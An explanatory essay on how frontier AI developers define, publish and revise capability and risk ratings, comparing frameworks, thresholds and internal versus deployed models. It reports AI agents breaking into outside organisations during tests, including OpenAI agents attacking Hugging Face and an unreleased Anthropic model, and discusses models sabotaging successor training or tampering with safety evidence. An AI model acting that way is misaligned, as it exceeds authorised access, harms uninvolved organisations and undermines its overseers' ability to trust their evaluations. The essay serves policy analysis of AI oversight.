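# Rating what AI models can do and how safe they are, and revising the ratings after incidents

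## What a rating says about an AI model

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised its published rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The change means that Anthropic had become less sure of its models, even though "low" sounds reassuring on its own.

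Developers of the most capable AI systems publish ratings for a few severe dangers, most often help with biological weapons, hacking, and the automation of AI research. Each rating summarizes many tests and arguments in a word or a level. Developers use it to decide whether to release a model and with what protections, and outsiders use it to decide how far to rely on the model.

### Capability and risk

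A capability rating is a published level for what a model can do in one field, usually without considering the safeguards around it. A risk rating is a published judgement of how likely serious harm is, given the model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. A safety rating expresses the same judgement on a reversed scale, so a lower safety rating means a higher risk rating.

Both kinds of rating appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model, giving test results and ratings.) For weapons, Anthropic gives a capability rating: the model has reached CB-1, the threshold for meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts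 needed to make a novel one. For misalignment, it gives a risk rating, the "low" from August. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the CB-1 rating because they are the same model, but the risk from each may differ. Fable 5.1 is available to the general public with filters on dangerous biology requests, while Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted users with looser filters.

Capability and risk ratings can rank threats in opposite orders. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, for two weapons threats. For known weapons, the model had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge. The safeguards included real-time filters, vetting of users exempt from them, and protection against theft, and Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, Anthropic judged that the model could not yet give real help, listed only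 continued monitoring of capabilities as a safeguard, and rated the risk "low", with substantial uncertainty. Safeguards probably explain part of the lower rating for known weapons, though Anthropic also called the novel-weapons threat inherently uncertain and described its worst case as far worse than COVID-19.

Anthropic's risk ratings concern catastrophic harm, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A model could break into several companies without doing harm on that scale, so a "low" rating does not mean that it won't. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic still left cyberattacks out of its core threats. He understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thought that the company has to deal with them in practice.

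### Tightening and relaxing

Suppose a developer tests how well a model can hack, and during the test the model breaks into an outside company's computers. The break-in shows that the model can defeat real defences, which is a reason to raise its capability rating for cyberattack. It also shows that the model attacked a target nobody had authorised and that the barriers around the test failed, which are reasons to lower its safety rating.

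*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes two developments from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, and there was early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the top level for cyber capability on OpenAI's own scale. The company treated these as separate developments, but both led it towards stronger monitoring, alignment work and containment during training.

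To *tighten* a rating is to move it towards more caution, and to *relax* it is to move it towards less. These terms are clearer than "raise" and "lower" because rating scales can run in either direction. Changing a capability rating from High to Critical tightens it, as does changing a risk rating from "very low" to "low". A developer that decided a model had not reached CB-2 after all would be relaxing the model's rating.

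Anthropic itself has mixed up adjacent ratings. The summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary and recorded the error in the card's changelog on 25 June. A developer can also raise its risk estimate without changing the headline word. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned autonomous action very low but "not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, very low but higher than for its predecessors. Someone who tracked only the headline word would have seen no change until August.

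### The scales in use

There is no common scale for rating AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A framework sets out a developer's levels and what it will do at each. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, and nine of them set capability thresholds. A threshold is the stated capability at which a model enters a level and the developer must add further safeguards.

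OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as capabilities that could open unprecedented ones. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Anthropic leaves the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

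| Developer and levels | What it rates | Who decides | What follows | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, Critical | Capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Management, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | High: security controls during development, safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development too | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
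| Anthropic: CB-1, CB-2 | Capability to help make known (CB-1) or novel (CB-2) chemical and biological weapons | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | CB-1: filters, access controls, protection of the model from theft. CB-2: protections at least as strong over more kinds of use, and recommendations to policymakers | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| Anthropic: worded ratings such as "very low" and "low" | Risk left after safeguards, threat by threat | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No fixed safeguard; Anthropic explains whether benefits justify the risk | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
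| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Levels | Capability relevant to misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment | The company | Security and deployment safeguards, with conditions for halting | METR (December 2025), quoting version 3.0 |
| Microsoft: low, medium, high, critical | Capability in weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and advanced autonomy | The company | Decisions about safeguards and deployment | METR (December 2025) |
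| Meta: moderate, high, critical | How far a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological scenario | The company | Meta stops development if the risk is critical and it cannot mitigate it | METR (December 2025) |

In every case the developer rates its own models. The labels mean different things at different companies, so a "critical" rating from one and a "high" rating from another are not enough to show which model is more dangerous. Google DeepMind uses "critical" in the name of all its levels. Microsoft rates a model critical if it makes a known weapon significantly easier for a low-skilled person to produce and deliver, whereas OpenAI reserves Critical in biology for a highly dangerous novel threat, or for a model that can complete the whole laboratory process without human intervention.

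The scales also differ in what they commit a developer to. Under its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Anthropic rates risk in words, but version 3.4 of its policy does not require the company to add a safeguard when a risk goes from "very low" to "low", and it does not tie either word to a probability. However, if Anthropic found the industry-wide risk high and justified carrying on partly by comparison with other developers, it would have to publish further analysis. If that comparison played a major role, the Board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would also have to approve the report.

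It is uncertain how far any of these pairings binds developers in practice. Mowshowitz expects a developer to rewrite a threshold if its model crosses it in some seemingly harmless way, and to act as though the threshold had been crossed if its model falls just short but is plainly dangerous. He would still like developers to honour thresholds in the first case, because commitments exist for the moment when a company has a release pending and reasons to think the rule should not apply. That seems right, but if a developer can renegotiate a rating's consequence when it falls due, the rating is still informative but is weaker evidence of what the developer will do next.

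### Uses, and the documents that carry them

The most direct use of a capability rating is to trigger safeguards, which can differ by domain even at the same level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, works out which safeguards a High rating triggers at OpenAI. In biology and chemistry, it triggers security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse once outsiders get access. In cybersecurity, it triggers those and probably also safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI's own staff use the model on a large scale. For AI self-improvement, it triggers only security controls.

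Ratings also affect the safeguards a model is released with. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 fall short of CB-2, and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as the model before it. Because the new model was stronger at hacking, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in its cyber filters and accepted that they would block some of its customers' harmless work.

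Ratings also inform the public. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this before release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company needed to be open with the public and with safety and security specialists. Governments have begun to ask for the rating scales themselves. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capability. The European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

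A system card gives the ratings for one model at its release. The framework sets out the rules for rating and usually doesn't rate particular models. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which rates the overall risk from its activities. The report covers all its publicly deployed models, and those internal models (models that only its staff use) that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered. It also distinguishes the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already impose from the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

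Each Risk Report has a coverage date, the last day for which Anthropic commits to including all relevant events. Under version 3.4, this date may be up to 30 days before publication. The 186-page August 2026 report had a coverage date of 15 July, as Mowshowitz notes. A report may include later events, but Anthropic does not promise to cover them completely. Between reports, the company publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model to the public, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. The newest rating for a recent model may therefore be in a system card, while the fullest argument for it is in an older Risk Report.

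### From safety levels to Risk Reports

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing their own frameworks, and four more joined later. Anthropic based its early versions on numbered AI Safety Levels, which at first classified both models and safeguards but from October 2024 classified only safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), published in May 2025, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to determine whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Its policy page said that confidently ruling out the threshold for automated AI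 research required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.0, which took effect that month, introduced Risk Reports and separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still uses AI Safety Levels for its current safeguards, but dropped them for future capabilities because it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". For those capabilities, it now asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic concedes that this flexibility means one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

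## Defining the levels of a rating

Before a developer rates any model, it has to decide how to define its rating levels. It can use words, numbers or pass/fail thresholds, and rate each field separately or give one overall rating. It can count safeguards or ignore them, and measure the total danger or only what its own models add. The same evidence can produce different ratings depending on these choices.

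### Words, numbers and thresholds

A pass/fail threshold is the easiest kind of level to attach an action to. Anthropic built its original policy on if-then commitments: if a model exceeded a certain capability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. This lets the developer argue about the threshold before it has a release at stake. But a model just short of the threshold triggers nothing, although it may be nearly as dangerous as one just past it. To address this, Anthropic at first required a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the threshold, measured in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). It dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the right buffer confidently. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the margin.

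Numbers let outsiders compare a risk with what they are willing to accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) want developers to state their risk tolerance, meaning the most risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Otherwise, they argue, a developer sets its tolerance implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders have trouble scrutinising it or noticing when it becomes looser. Ranges suit these probabilities better than precise figures, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. A figure such as "0.3% a year" would rest on the same judgement as "low" while looking more scientific. A range such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year" also rests on judgement, but it shows the uncertainty and still rules out higher and lower probabilities.

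Verbal ratings are easy to remember and avoid false precision, but they fail if nobody defines them. For example, if a report rates the risk of a catastrophe "very low", a health official might take this to mean 1 in 10,000 a year and an insurer might take it to mean 1 in 50. If both would tolerate 1 in 1,000, the official's figure is a tenth of that limit, which supports letting the company carry on. The insurer's figure is 20 times the limit, which supports refusing cover until the company adds safeguards. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, the official would expect an average of 1,000 deaths a year and the insurer 200,000.

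The readers also had to guess what period the rating covered. A risk of 1 in 50 a year comes to about 18% over ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰), so someone who assumed a decade would make a very different decision from someone who assumed a year.

Like Anthropic's policy, the summary of findings in its February 2026 Risk Report gives no probability for "low" or "very low". The report is more exact about severity. For sabotage by a model inside an important organisation, Anthropic prioritises cases that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half. It also gives two examples to show what its likelihood terms mean. If models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work, Anthropic would consider such an impact "very unlikely". If models did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it would consider the impact "highly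 plausible". These examples help, but most real cases fall between them.

Anthropic also uses the words differently in different parts of the February report. It rates the risk from automated research "very low" in the summary table but calls it "low for the time being" in the body. The table lists three threats as "very low" (two of them "not negligible") and one as "low", but just after it Anthropic describes all four as low.

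The August 2026 report defines more precisely what Anthropic is rating. According to Mowshowitz, it treats misalignment risk as the expected catastrophic harm left after mitigation, and breaks each part of that risk into three factors:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that nobody prevents

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity, but doesn't know how anyone would add up the terms or use the result. The formula does show that a rating can worsen because safeguards got weaker, even if the model is no more likely to misbehave. But a reader would still need to know which values count as "low" to turn the result into a rating.

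Vague words can also weaken the evidence behind a rating. In February, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to rate the risk from automated research. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that this answer covers everything from 0% to 50%, and suggests adding an option closer to "very low", such as a chance below 1%. The 50% refers to the chance of replacing a junior researcher, which is far from causing a catastrophe, so it does not show what "very low" means as a rating of catastrophic risk. METR agreed with the rating, but relied substantially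 on outside evidence, including its own tests of the model.

### One rating or one per field

In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework with a scorecard for each model. OpenAI scored models low, medium, high or critical in four fields: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. The worst score set the overall rating, so a model that scored low in three fields and critical in the fourth would be rated critical. The main argument for this rule is that an average would hide the dangerous field.

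The rule can also hide increases in risk. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium overall in 2024 because it scored medium for persuasion and low in the other three fields. Later that year, it also rated o1 medium overall, although o1 had reached medium for weapons too. Anyone following only the overall rating would have missed the change in the weapons rating, which was more worrying than the persuasion rating. The rule also doesn't account for how risks add up. If a model poses an independent 1% risk of disaster in each of four fields, the chance of at least one disaster is about 3.9%, but the risk in the worst field is still only 1%.

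OpenAI replaced the scorecard in April 2025. Version 2 of the framework dropped the overall rating, the low and medium levels, and persuasion as a tracked field. OpenAI now only rates the remaining fields individually. This is better for choosing safeguards, because a filter on biology questions doesn't prevent hacking.

Anthropic also rates each threat separately. It promises an overall risk assessment as well, but version 3.4 of its policy has no rule for combining the separate ratings. A developer that wants an overall rating could require it to be at least as strict as the worst field's rating, and allow it to be stricter when several moderate risks add up.

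### Before or after safeguards

In its 2023 scorecard, OpenAI rated every field before and after mitigations. It could deploy a model only if the score after mitigations was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. In version 2, OpenAI first rates the capability and then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

A rating that triggers safeguards has to describe the model without them. Suppose a High rating obliges a developer to install a filter, and the developer then rates the model again with the filter on. If the rating falls to Medium, it no longer obliges the developer to keep the filter, even though the model would still be rated High without it.

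A capability rating also stays accurate for longer. Stelling and colleagues note that attackers may find new methods, so a developer may have to update its safeguards even if the model's capabilities stay the same. But people outside the company are exposed to the model with its safeguards on, so they can't judge how much danger they are in from a capability rating alone. Stelling and colleagues would link the two measures by having a developer name a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards, and commit to meeting the standard once the sign appears. The developer would also have to show why meeting the standard keeps the remaining risk within its stated tolerance, and pause if it can't meet the standard.

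### Absolute risk and added risk

Suppose five developers offer equally capable models with equally weak filters. A terrorist whom one company turns away can go to another. Each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing its model would change very little, even if the five models together are very dangerous. The risk that one company adds is therefore useful for deciding whether that company should stop alone, but it is a poor guide to whether the world is safe.

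Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer commits the company to an absolute standard regardless of what other developers do, though its Risk Reports assess both absolute risk and risk relative to other developers. Anthropic estimates absolute risk as if every developer were like itself, so the real risk is higher if its competitors are more careless.

The argument for judging a model by the risk it adds is strongest when a pause would change nothing, but every developer can make that argument at once. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. Anthropic offers some protection by promising to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk others already impose. It also promises to delay development of a highly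 capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise to delay applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

A developer also needs to know a lot about its competitors to compare itself with them, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a promise applies. A developer knows far more about its own models and safeguards, so it makes sense to publish the absolute rating first and use added risk only as an argument about what to do next.

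### What studies of the frameworks found

Stelling and colleagues, then all at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. They used 65 weighted criteria covering how a developer identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. They published a score for each developer on each criterion, with their reasoning and supporting quotations. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

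A hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is good evidence that the standard isn't impossibly high, because each of those practices is already used by at least one developer. It doesn't show that one company could easily adopt them all.

The imaginary company would score highest on governance, at 75%, and lowest on analysing and evaluating risk, at 39%, which includes setting a risk tolerance. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and many used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Developers therefore have less to copy from their peers when defining levels than when improving governance.

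These percentages measure documents, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly, and a careless one could score well by promising more than it does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their scoring involves judgement and rewards the presence of a commitment more than its quality. Their criteria follow a scheme by Campos and colleagues and adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Siméon Campos also co-wrote the scoring study. Stelling and colleagues accept that low marks may be natural in such a young field. The gaps between developers are probably more informative than the marks.

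Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) studied only version 2 of OpenAI's framework and gave it no score. They examined how strongly the text binds the company, for instance whether it requires an action, encourages it or only allows it. They also compared the risks it covers with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks. They found that OpenAI asks for evaluation of only a small minority of these risks, and that its chief executive may still deploy models with very dangerous capabilities. They conclude that the framework does not guarantee any risk mitigation. The narrow coverage is partly deliberate, because OpenAI wrote the framework for severe harms. The finding about the chief executive is more troubling, because a precise threshold achieves little if one person can waive the measures it triggers.

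### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Anthropic reworded two of the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* within five months of publishing version 3.0. The table summarises the February and April texts and the one in force since July.

| Threshold | Version | What a model or models must do to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research | 3.0 (24 February 2026) | Be able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
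| Automated research | 3.1 (2 April) | Either be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or plausibly be a major cause of progress at double the rate expected without significant AI help |
| Automated research | 3.4 (8 July) | As in April, except that progress must also be double the fastest extended pace seen before AI contributed significantly |
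| Novel weapons | 3.0 (24 February) | Significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make and use a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| Novel weapons | 3.3 (26 May) | Let a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists, for a weapon at least comparable to COVID-19 |

Anthropic changed the research threshold in April in response to readers who had found the February wording ambiguous. It could have meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the progress their work produces, which differ because twice the input rarely gives twice the output. Anthropic chose the second meaning, so doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, so a doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

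The April wording also covers acceleration without full automation, which METR had criticised Anthropic's February assessment for overlooking. In METR's example, progress could speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of the research.

The July change made the threshold harder to reach. In an invented example, AI progress peaked at 10 points a year before AI tools helped much, would have slowed to 5 by now without them, and runs at 10 with them. This can cross the threshold under the April wording, since 10 is double 5, but not under the July wording, which also requires progress to reach 20, double the earlier peak. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI progress speeds up further progress, and that a constant or slowing pace might simply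 continue.

This reason makes sense, and the historical comparison is easier for outsiders to check than an estimate of what would have happened without AI. But the timing is awkward, because the new wording took effect a week before the coverage date of the August Risk Report. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about that report, notes that Anthropic found its models' capabilities growing faster than linearly, but not at the doubled rate the threshold requires.

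Anthropic tightened the novel-weapons threshold by lowering the harm required, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it. It also relaxed the threshold by requiring the model to stand in for a rare expert, where significant help had been enough before. Anthropic said only that the new version better tracks the threat it is concerned about. Mowshowitz considers a shortage of experts a reasonable main scenario, but worries about a threshold that ignores every other route to a weapon.

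More broadly, Mowshowitz argues that a commitment should bind even when it is inconvenient. He thinks thresholds should be much harder to change than they are now, especially in response to a pending event, and that companies should accept some real disadvantages from keeping a rule even when it has come to look foolish. But he doesn't want thresholds to be permanent, since companies would never write strict rules if they could never relax them.

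One defence of changing thresholds is that developers wrote the early ones before they understood what they were measuring. Anthropic's first policy included a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. In October 2024, it decided that the capability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify the stronger safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, defends the February rewrite on related grounds. GovAI argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow, although other developers may weaken theirs in response.

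Both sides have a point, but the reply justifies correcting a threshold, not the timing of the correction. Rewording a threshold also has wider effects than relaxing one model's rating, because it applies to every later model. Anthropic publishes a changelog and marked-up versions of most changes, so outsiders can see what changed. It could also rate its current models under both the old and the new wording for one reporting period. If the results differed, outsiders would know that the new wording had changed the rating.

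### A test for a well-defined level

Whoever writes a definition can test it by giving it to two competent assessors who have never discussed it, along with the same evidence about a model. The assessors should put the model at the same level, and each should be able to name a result that would have changed their answer. To make this possible, the definition has to specify the harm, who could cause it, the baseline for comparison and whether safeguards count. If it uses a probability, it also has to state the period the probability covers.

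"Very low" fails the test on its own, as the official and the insurer showed. The May threshold for novel weapons does better. Anthropic specifies a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, puts the number of leading specialists in the hundreds, and compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise as stronger models become common. The assessors could still disagree about whether a model substitutes for an expert. For the July research threshold, they could both measure the historical pace of progress from past models, but each would have to estimate how fast progress would be today without AI. They could therefore agree about everything the model has done and still disagree about whether it has reached the threshold.

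## Choosing which model sets the rating

Most developers have several models in use at once. In August 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users, sold other models such as Claude Opus 5, and had a stronger model that only its staff could use. A developer that publishes one rating for the whole company has to decide which of its models the rating describes. It could follow any of four rules:

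- Rate every model separately.
- Let the most capable deployed model set one company-wide rating.
- Let the most capable model set the rating, even if it is internal.
- Let the riskiest combination of model, safeguards and users set the rating.

### Rating every model separately

Rating each model separately is most useful to someone choosing a model. A hospital that wants a small, cheap model to sort its letters learns little from a rating of the company's strongest one. Separate ratings also let the developer fit safeguards to each model, so that it doesn't block harmless work on a model too weak to be dangerous.

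The trouble is that testing takes a lot of time and expert work. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic brought in panels of biology and chemistry specialists. It also held a 16-hour exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, paired with experts in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. METR had access to the model for ten business days and received its scores on 212 benchmarks, but could make only a preliminary assessment of one capability, AI research.

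No developer could do all this for every model it trains. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. For models that do not advance the frontier, it may also skip expensive work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Anthropic says the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is sensible, but it makes a weaker model's rating depend partly on tests of a stronger one. Anthropic makes a similar compromise in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it promises to assess each model that a Risk Report has to cover but expects to analyse similar models together and justify the grouping.

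### Letting the most capable deployed model decide

If the most capable deployed model sets the rating, the developer needs only one full round of tests. The rule also looks cautious, because if a company's strongest model can't help someone make a weapon, its weaker models probably can't either. And a developer can't get a favorable rating by testing a small model while selling a powerful one.

But there may not be a single most capable model. The table gives Anthropic's results for three models it released between June and September 2026. The capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. CoBench is an internal test in which a model has to find the causes of real technical problems that Anthropic's engineers solved.

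| Measure | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index (95% interval) | 161.98 (158.20–169.00) | 160.73 (157.35–167.11) | 159.46 (156.30–165.46) |
| Virology questions, updated version of the test | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Virology questions, older version of the test | not given | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| CoBench | Slightly below Opus 5 | Highest of the three | Lowest of the three |

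Mythos 5.1 leads on the index, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be wrong. Opus 5 leads on CoBench, but Anthropic suspects this is a quirk of the test, because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations and staff find Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. In virology, updating the test reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't consider those differences meaningful. The order is clearer for hacking, where Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost every cyber test in its system card.

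The developer can easily fix this fault by letting the most capable model in each field set the rating for that field. Where two models are too close in capability to tell apart, the developer can use the stricter of their results.

The rule is harder to repair when models have different safeguards. Suppose a company sells two models, B and C, and people try 10,000 times to use each for the same dangerous task. All the figures are invented.

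| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that the safeguards miss | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Attempts that get through | 10 | 500 |
| Success rate once through | 60% | 20% |
| Successes | 6 | 100 |

Model C produces almost 17 times as many successes as Model B, even though B is three times as capable. The two would be equally dangerous only if B's safeguards missed 1 attempt in 60. If the company based its risk rating on B and its safeguards, the rating would leave out 100 of the 106 successes.

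The same rule works better for setting safeguards than for rating risk. If the company gave C the safeguards that B's capability calls for, only 10 attempts on C would get through and about 2 of them would succeed. But filters built for a stronger model may block some of the harmless work of C's users. A company-wide capability rating can therefore be safe if every model gets the safeguards that rating calls for, but it is misleading if the company gives them only to its strongest model and describes all its models as equally well protected.

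The comparison assumes that each success does the same harm and that attackers try both models equally often. If a success with B did 20 times the harm, B would be slightly worse overall. If B attracted more than about 167,000 attempts while C still had 10,000, B would produce more successes than C. Both cases are reasons to consider harm and the number of users as well as safeguards, but neither justifies looking at capability alone.

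A gap like the one between B and C exists in practice. Anthropic restricts dual-use biology research (work that could serve medicine or weapons) more widely on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 than on Opus 5. Fable 5.1's cyber filters are also more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. A careful developer would do this, since the Mythos models are stronger overall. Opus 5 could still be riskier in some field, depending on how much each set of safeguards misses, which the capability scores don't measure.

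Records of real misuse weakly support the worry about lesser models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all of which involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models rather than the more capable Mythos class. These cases can't show that an attempt on a weaker model is more likely to succeed, because the general public couldn't use a Mythos-class model until June 2026, and Opus was the strongest model on general sale before then. They do show that a company monitoring only its top model would have missed the misuse that Anthropic found.

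### Counting internal models

A deployed-only rule also leaves out internal models, sometimes when a rating matters most. Anthropic put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February 2026 and published its system card on 7 April, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the card. For those six weeks, the rule would still have based the rating on Opus 4.6, although Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a "striking leap" beyond it.

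Keeping a model inside the company reduces some risks, because fewer people can ask it for help with a weapon and the developer knows who they are. It reduces the risk from misalignment much less. In its policy, Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage by AI systems to be greatest, in the near term, inside major AI companies. A model used there could influence how the company trains its successors and tamper with the evidence the company uses to judge whether they are safe. Internal models have also already caused trouble outside the company. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and an unreleased model was responsible for one of the break-ins, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes.

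The best-documented case of a company rating an internal model is Anthropic's Model 2, which the company described in its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic considered the model "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5 and had no plans to release it. Anthropic's staff used it heavily to write software, generate training data for AI models and automate other engineering work.

Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. On Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. The error bars were wide, and Mythos 5's interval in the September system card spans more than nine points, so the index alone is weak evidence of a difference between the two models. Mowshowitz also gives scores on a test, almost certainly CoBench, of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos 5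 scored 50.3% and Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff completely would score at least 85%.

Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic may not have given it the general skills that a product needs. If he is right, an index built from many benchmarks is a poor way to choose the most capable internal model, since the company may have trained that model for a few kinds of work. For the risk from automated research, the 12.5-point gap on the research test is probably more relevant than the gap on the index.

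Anthropic may have included Model 2 in the report because the policy required it or because it chose to. The policy requires coverage of internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports covered, including, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. That requirement probably applied here, because the previous full Risk Report was from February, when the strongest model was Opus 4.6, and Model 2 was much more capable. This would also explain why the August report covered Model 1, another internal model, which was only about as capable as Mythos 5.

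If Anthropic had rated only deployed models, Mythos 5 would have set the rating. The headline would probably still have gone from "very low" to "low", since the company attributed that change to recent incidents, not to Model 2. But the public would not have learned from the report that Anthropic's staff were relying on a stronger model than any it sold, or that this model was helping to make training data for other models. Nor would it have learned that Anthropic had not put Model 2 through the full set of tests it runs before a release, a gap that The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out.

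That gap shows the main difficulty with letting an internal model set the rating. Developers test models thoroughly just before release, and an internal model may never be released. A rating based on it may describe the right model but rest on less evidence. A developer might also be tempted to leave an internal model untested to avoid having to determine that it poses greater risks. It would be safer to require the tests once staff use a model heavily, whether or not anyone plans to sell it.

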